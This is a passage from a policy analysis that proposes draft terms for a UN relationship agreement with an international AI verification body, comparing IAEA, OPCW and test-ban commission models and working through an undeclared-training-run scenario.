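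*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most of the mechanisms best suited to a treaty still need research or are speculative. An AI body that started work soon would therefore have to rely on people with access to secret information.

AI also differs in its politics and its pace of change. The two countries with most of the strongest developers both hold a veto in the Security Council, and capabilities change within months. A limit on computing power becomes outdated as developers learn to get more out of each operation, so *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expects such limits to need continual adjustment. A relationship agreement is a poor place for these limits, because the General Assembly would normally have to approve each amendment.

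### Draft wording for eleven terms

Where the table advises against a term, the draft wording is a replacement for it.

| Term | Judgement | Model | Draft wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Seek | OPCW | "The United Nations recognizes the Organization as independent and autonomous. The Organization gives due regard to United Nations policies on AI." |
| Channel to the Security Council | Seek | IAEA | "The Director-General sends reports directly to the Security Council and the General Assembly, with a copy to the Secretary-General." |
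| Right to speak | Seek | IAEA | "The Director-General may brief the Security Council at its invitation and needs no other permission." |
| Travel documents | Seek | OPCW | "Inspectors may use the United Nations laissez-passer. Either side may end this arrangement with 24 months' notice." |
| Payment for requested work | Seek | IAEA Board's decision of 2015 | "The Organization begins work that a United Nations organ requests once both sides have agreed who pays." |
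| Interim arrangements | Seek | OPCW and test-ban commission | "This agreement applies to the Preparatory Commission from signature, and to the Organization once the treaty is in force." |
| Reports of breaches | Accept for grave breaches only | OPCW | "The Organization reports a grave breach to the Security Council and the General Assembly within 14 days of finding it." |
| Information requests | Accept for findings only | OPCW | "At the Security Council's request, the Organization supplies its findings and reasons, as far as its treaty allows." |
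| Advisory opinions | Accept, but do not rely on them | IAEA | "The General Assembly authorizes the Organization to seek advisory opinions on legal questions arising from its work." |
| Confidentiality that gives way to the Security Council | Avoid | World Bank, 1947 | "Nothing in this agreement obliges the Organization to disclose weights, code, training or user data, chip locations or informants' names." |
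| Budget review by the General Assembly | Avoid | OPCW | "The Organization follows United Nations financial practices as far as practicable and publishes its audited accounts." |

### Terms worth seeking

The OPCW's status clause, in the UN General Assembly's *Cooperation between the United Nations* (2001), leaves little room for the kind of argument that arose over the word "aegis". "Due regard" is also safer for an AI body than the IAEA's duty to conform.

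Governments without large AI companies may dislike the word "independent", because they have votes in the General Assembly and a body independent of the Assembly could end up controlled by its two largest members. That danger is real, but the status clause neither creates nor removes it. Under the superintelligence draft, the governing council would begin with only the United States and China, whatever the UN called the organization.

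The IAEA agreement is the better model for reporting to the Security Council because it names no intermediary, whereas the OPCW has to wait for the Secretary-General to pass its reports on. An AI body that reports directly could also send the Secretary-General a copy. This would largely preserve the benefit of his influence, since he can bring a threat to the Council himself.

The AI body's Director-General should have a right to speak to the Security Council without a mandate from the governing organ. The OPCW requires such a mandate, and a suspected state's allies on the organ could delay it by abstaining. A Director-General who needs no mandate might reveal a company's secret while answering a hostile question, or go beyond what the members have agreed. But the Council can hear him in private, and the body's treaty would still forbid him to disclose secrets. It isn't worth bargaining for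 a standing right to attend Council meetings, which none of the three bodies has.

Travel documents matter because the superintelligence draft gives a state 24 hours to open a suspected site, and an inspector waiting for a visa would miss that deadline. The UN laissez-passer does not replace a visa, so the founding treaty must also require members to issue long-term visas in advance. Relying on the laissez-passer would make the body dependent on the UN, and a hostile majority in the Assembly could press for the document to be withdrawn. Two years' notice, compared with the IAEA's six months, would give the body time to persuade governments to accept its own travel document.

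All three agreements leave payment to later talks, so the best model is the IAEA Board's decision to monitor the Iran deal only if funds were available. An AI body would need the same protection because its checks could be expensive. Some methods that Baker and colleagues describe involve repeating part of a training run on a separate, trusted cluster, which the body would have to build or rent.

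The drawback is that governments could block an unwelcome investigation by not paying for it, and the UN is short of cash. A reserve fund for urgent requests would help. The same condition should apply if the Secretary-General wants to borrow inspectors, as he may from the OPCW. The AI body should allow this, because it may be the only way for its inspectors to enter a state outside the treaty.

Interim terms are especially valuable for AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years to enter into force after it opened for signature, and several generations of AI models would appear in that time. A preparatory commission could use such a period to prepare for verification. Harack and colleagues estimate that serious work must begin at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before full verification of rules on AI development can start.

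The OPCW's agreement applied provisionally from signature, and the test-ban commission's agreement shows that the UN will make one with a preparatory body. Neither agreement covers succession, so the draft wording adds a provision for it. The best argument against an early agreement is that governments might settle for the preparatory commission and never ratify the treaty. The test-ban commission, for example, has lasted 30 years without the power to carry out inspections.

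### Terms to accept with a limit

The body should have to report only grave breaches, as the OPCW does, and not minor ones such as a chip register filed a week late. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, an AI treaty should define which breaches are grave, for example training above the limit, hiding a large cluster or refusing to admit inspectors. The 14-day deadline is meant to prevent a delay like the IAEA Board's in reporting Iran.

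The deadline could give governments another reason to avoid a finding, as the IAEA Board did with Iran in 2003. The founding treaty could weaken this incentive by requiring the inspectors' factual account to go to every member within a few days, whether or not anyone calls a vote.

Reporting also does not guarantee a response. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues from the case of Iran that consequences can take decades and that permanent members of the Security Council can shield their partners. With AI, those members would often be shielding their own companies, so the body should not count on its reports leading to penalties.

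Requests for information are harmless if the body answers with findings. The OPCW's clause contains a suitable limit, "in accordance with the provisions of the Convention", but it also lets the General Assembly request information, and 193 governments would see the answer. The draft wording therefore names only the Security Council.

A government could fairly ask why it should support sanctions based on conclusions it cannot check, particularly after the false claims about Iraq in 2003. The neutral data centre would be a good answer if it existed, because Security Council members could have their own tests run there without receiving the files. Until the centre is built, they would have to trust the inspectors or get the evidence from the accused state.

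The World Court is too slow for most disputes about AI. The General Assembly asked it for an opinion on nuclear weapons in December 1994 and received one in July 1996. A general authorization to request opinions, like the IAEA's, is better, but if the Assembly refuses to grant one, the founders would lose little by accepting the OPCW's terms, because they need a faster procedure in their own treaty anyway. Under the superintelligence draft, a state would have to acknowledge another member's concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.

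### Terms to avoid

The IAEA's confidentiality clause has an exception for the Security Council, and an AI body would make a serious mistake by copying it. A Security Council request for a company's files would probably count as a decision of substance, which a permanent member can veto. The United States and China could therefore block requests for their own developers' files, but Canada and South Korea could not. If the Security Council obtained a Canadian company's weights, they would go to 15 governments, including the home governments of the company's main competitors.

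The World Bank's 1947 clause has no such exception. An AI body should seek that clause, the right to judge for itself what would break a confidence, and a UN promise of secrecy like the one in the test-ban commission's agreement, as published by the United Nations.

Under an absolute bar, the body would still report that a violation took place, even if the violator used a company's trade secrets to hide evidence. The Security Council could then order the state to disclose the rest, as it did with Iraq in 2002. The bar would mainly stop governments from using the inspectors to learn secrets they could not otherwise get.

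Budget review matters less. The IAEA has sent its budget to the UN since the 1950s without obvious harm, and outside scrutiny can expose waste. But poorer countries in the Assembly may care more about access to AI than about inspections, and the clause would let them recommend every year that money be moved from inspections to access. Audited accounts would provide most of the scrutiny without giving the Assembly a say in priorities.

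### An undeclared training run under three sets of terms

Suppose an AI treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors at a declared data centre in a member state find logs of a run of 3 × 10²⁴ that the state never reported. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about that much computation to train its V3 model. On the assumptions in the superintelligence draft, 4,000 H100 chips could finish the run in about nine days. The inspectors want to return to find out whether the company behind the unreported run has copied its model to another site.

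The table shows what would happen if the AI body had copied both the founding rules and the UN agreement of each existing organization.

| | IAEA's terms | OPCW's terms | Test-ban commission's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to tell the UN | Board of Governors | Executive Council if the case is grave and urgent, otherwise the Conference | The members could send a report, but nobody could declare a breach |
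| Majority | More than half of those voting | 28 of 41 in the Executive Council, or two-thirds of those voting in the Conference | Normally consensus |
| Channel | Direct | Through the Secretary-General | Through the Secretary-General |
| Data that may travel | Whatever the Security Council requires, including secrets | Conclusions and relevant information, within the treaty's secrecy rules | Information within the treaty's rules, which the UN must keep confidential |
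| Who may speak to the Security Council | Director General, if invited | Director-General, if invited and mandated | Executive Secretary, if invited |
| Who pays for a second inspection | The Agency, or by consultation if the UN asked for it | The OPCW, or by separate arrangement if the UN asked for it | Nobody, because it cannot inspect |

An AI body on the test-ban commission's terms could not find the logs in the first place because, like the commission, it would have no inspectors. At most it would hold remote readings, perhaps of the data centre's power use, and pass them to its members.

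The other two sets of terms can give different results from the same votes. Suppose half the members want to report the run, a fifth are against and the rest abstain. The report would pass under the IAEA's rule. In the OPCW's Executive Council it would get about 20 votes and fail. The case could still go to the Conference, where abstentions don't count and the same proportions would be enough. But arranging that meeting would probably take governments weeks or months, and a company that needs nine days for a run could repeat it several times before then.

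The data centre's location also matters. If it were in Canada, the IAEA's terms would let the Security Council ask for the weights, while the OPCW's terms would probably let it ask only for evidence of the violation. If it were in the United States or China, the Security Council could discuss the report under either set of terms, but the host could veto any order.

Under the draft wording above, the AI body would have 14 days from its finding to send a report. The Director-General would send the report directly and could answer questions about it without a mandate. The weights would stay where they were. The body would pay for the second visit from its own budget because it would be enforcing its own treaty. The UN would pay only for extra work it requested.

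None of these terms would help the inspectors find a copy of the model at a secret site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably spot data centres with around 10,000 H100s or more, but the run in this example needed only 4,000. A developer could also split a run among several small data centres, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns. The inspectors would need a right to enter undeclared sites, which a relationship agreement with the UN cannot give them.

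### What only the founding treaty can supply

A relationship agreement cannot oblige a state to admit inspectors or a company to hand over its records. Krawec rates hardware inventories as hard to introduce because they require a central body with the power to demand them. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of chip locations. Only a ratified treaty can make inspections or registration compulsory.

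The voting rule for inspections is the most important term in that treaty. The superintelligence draft requires consensus in its governing council before inspectors can visit a suspected site. With the United States and China as the first members, each could block an inspection of itself, so the body would have the Security Council's main weakness even without any UN involvement. Under the OPCW's much stronger rule, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council object. The two governments might refuse to join under that rule. If the founders accept the consensus rule to bring them in, they should admit that inspectors can check either country only with its permission.

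The treaty must also control what the body tells its own members. The superintelligence draft sensibly forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices away from a training site, but it requires the body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. A company in a third country would have more to fear from that clause than from any of the three UN agreements. A better treaty would give all members the same findings and keep the raw files on site. It could also let a company's staff watch the inspectors at work, since companies own many of the secrets and have no seat in any of the body's organs.

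A body that cannot rely on the Security Council needs its own penalties. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests penalties that escalate from compulsory corrections and closer monitoring to suspended certification, and finally to referral, export controls and loss of access to shared computing power. The superintelligence draft would also let its council demand that a violator give up AI hardware. These measures could hurt a country that imports its chips, but would have less effect on the United States, whose companies design most of them. The members would probably have to add trade restrictions, as Trager and colleagues propose.

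The treaty should also set rules for funding and for dismissing the Director-General. The superintelligence draft would fund the body only from contributions by members of its governing council, which would at first be two governments. Either could stop the inspections by not paying. Requiring every member to contribute, and capping the largest share, would reduce that risk. Members should be able to dismiss the Director-General only for stated reasons, after a hearing and by a vote of two-thirds of all members. The vote to dismiss Bustani would have failed under that rule.

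The body must be able to change its technical limits quickly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the speed of AI development among the common criticisms of an "IAEA for AI". The superintelligence draft lets the Director-General lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it. That seems a reasonable compromise, although a council that needs consensus might often fail to approve the change.

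Entry into force is the hardest term to write. The test-ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, so any one of them can block it. An AI treaty that required ratification by the United States and China would give each of them the same power, but one that did not might begin without most of the developers it was meant to inspect. The founders could let the treaty take effect after a modest number of ratifications but suspend its limits on training until both countries had joined. Early members would then accept inspections first, without having to limit their own companies while the largest competitors continued training without limits.
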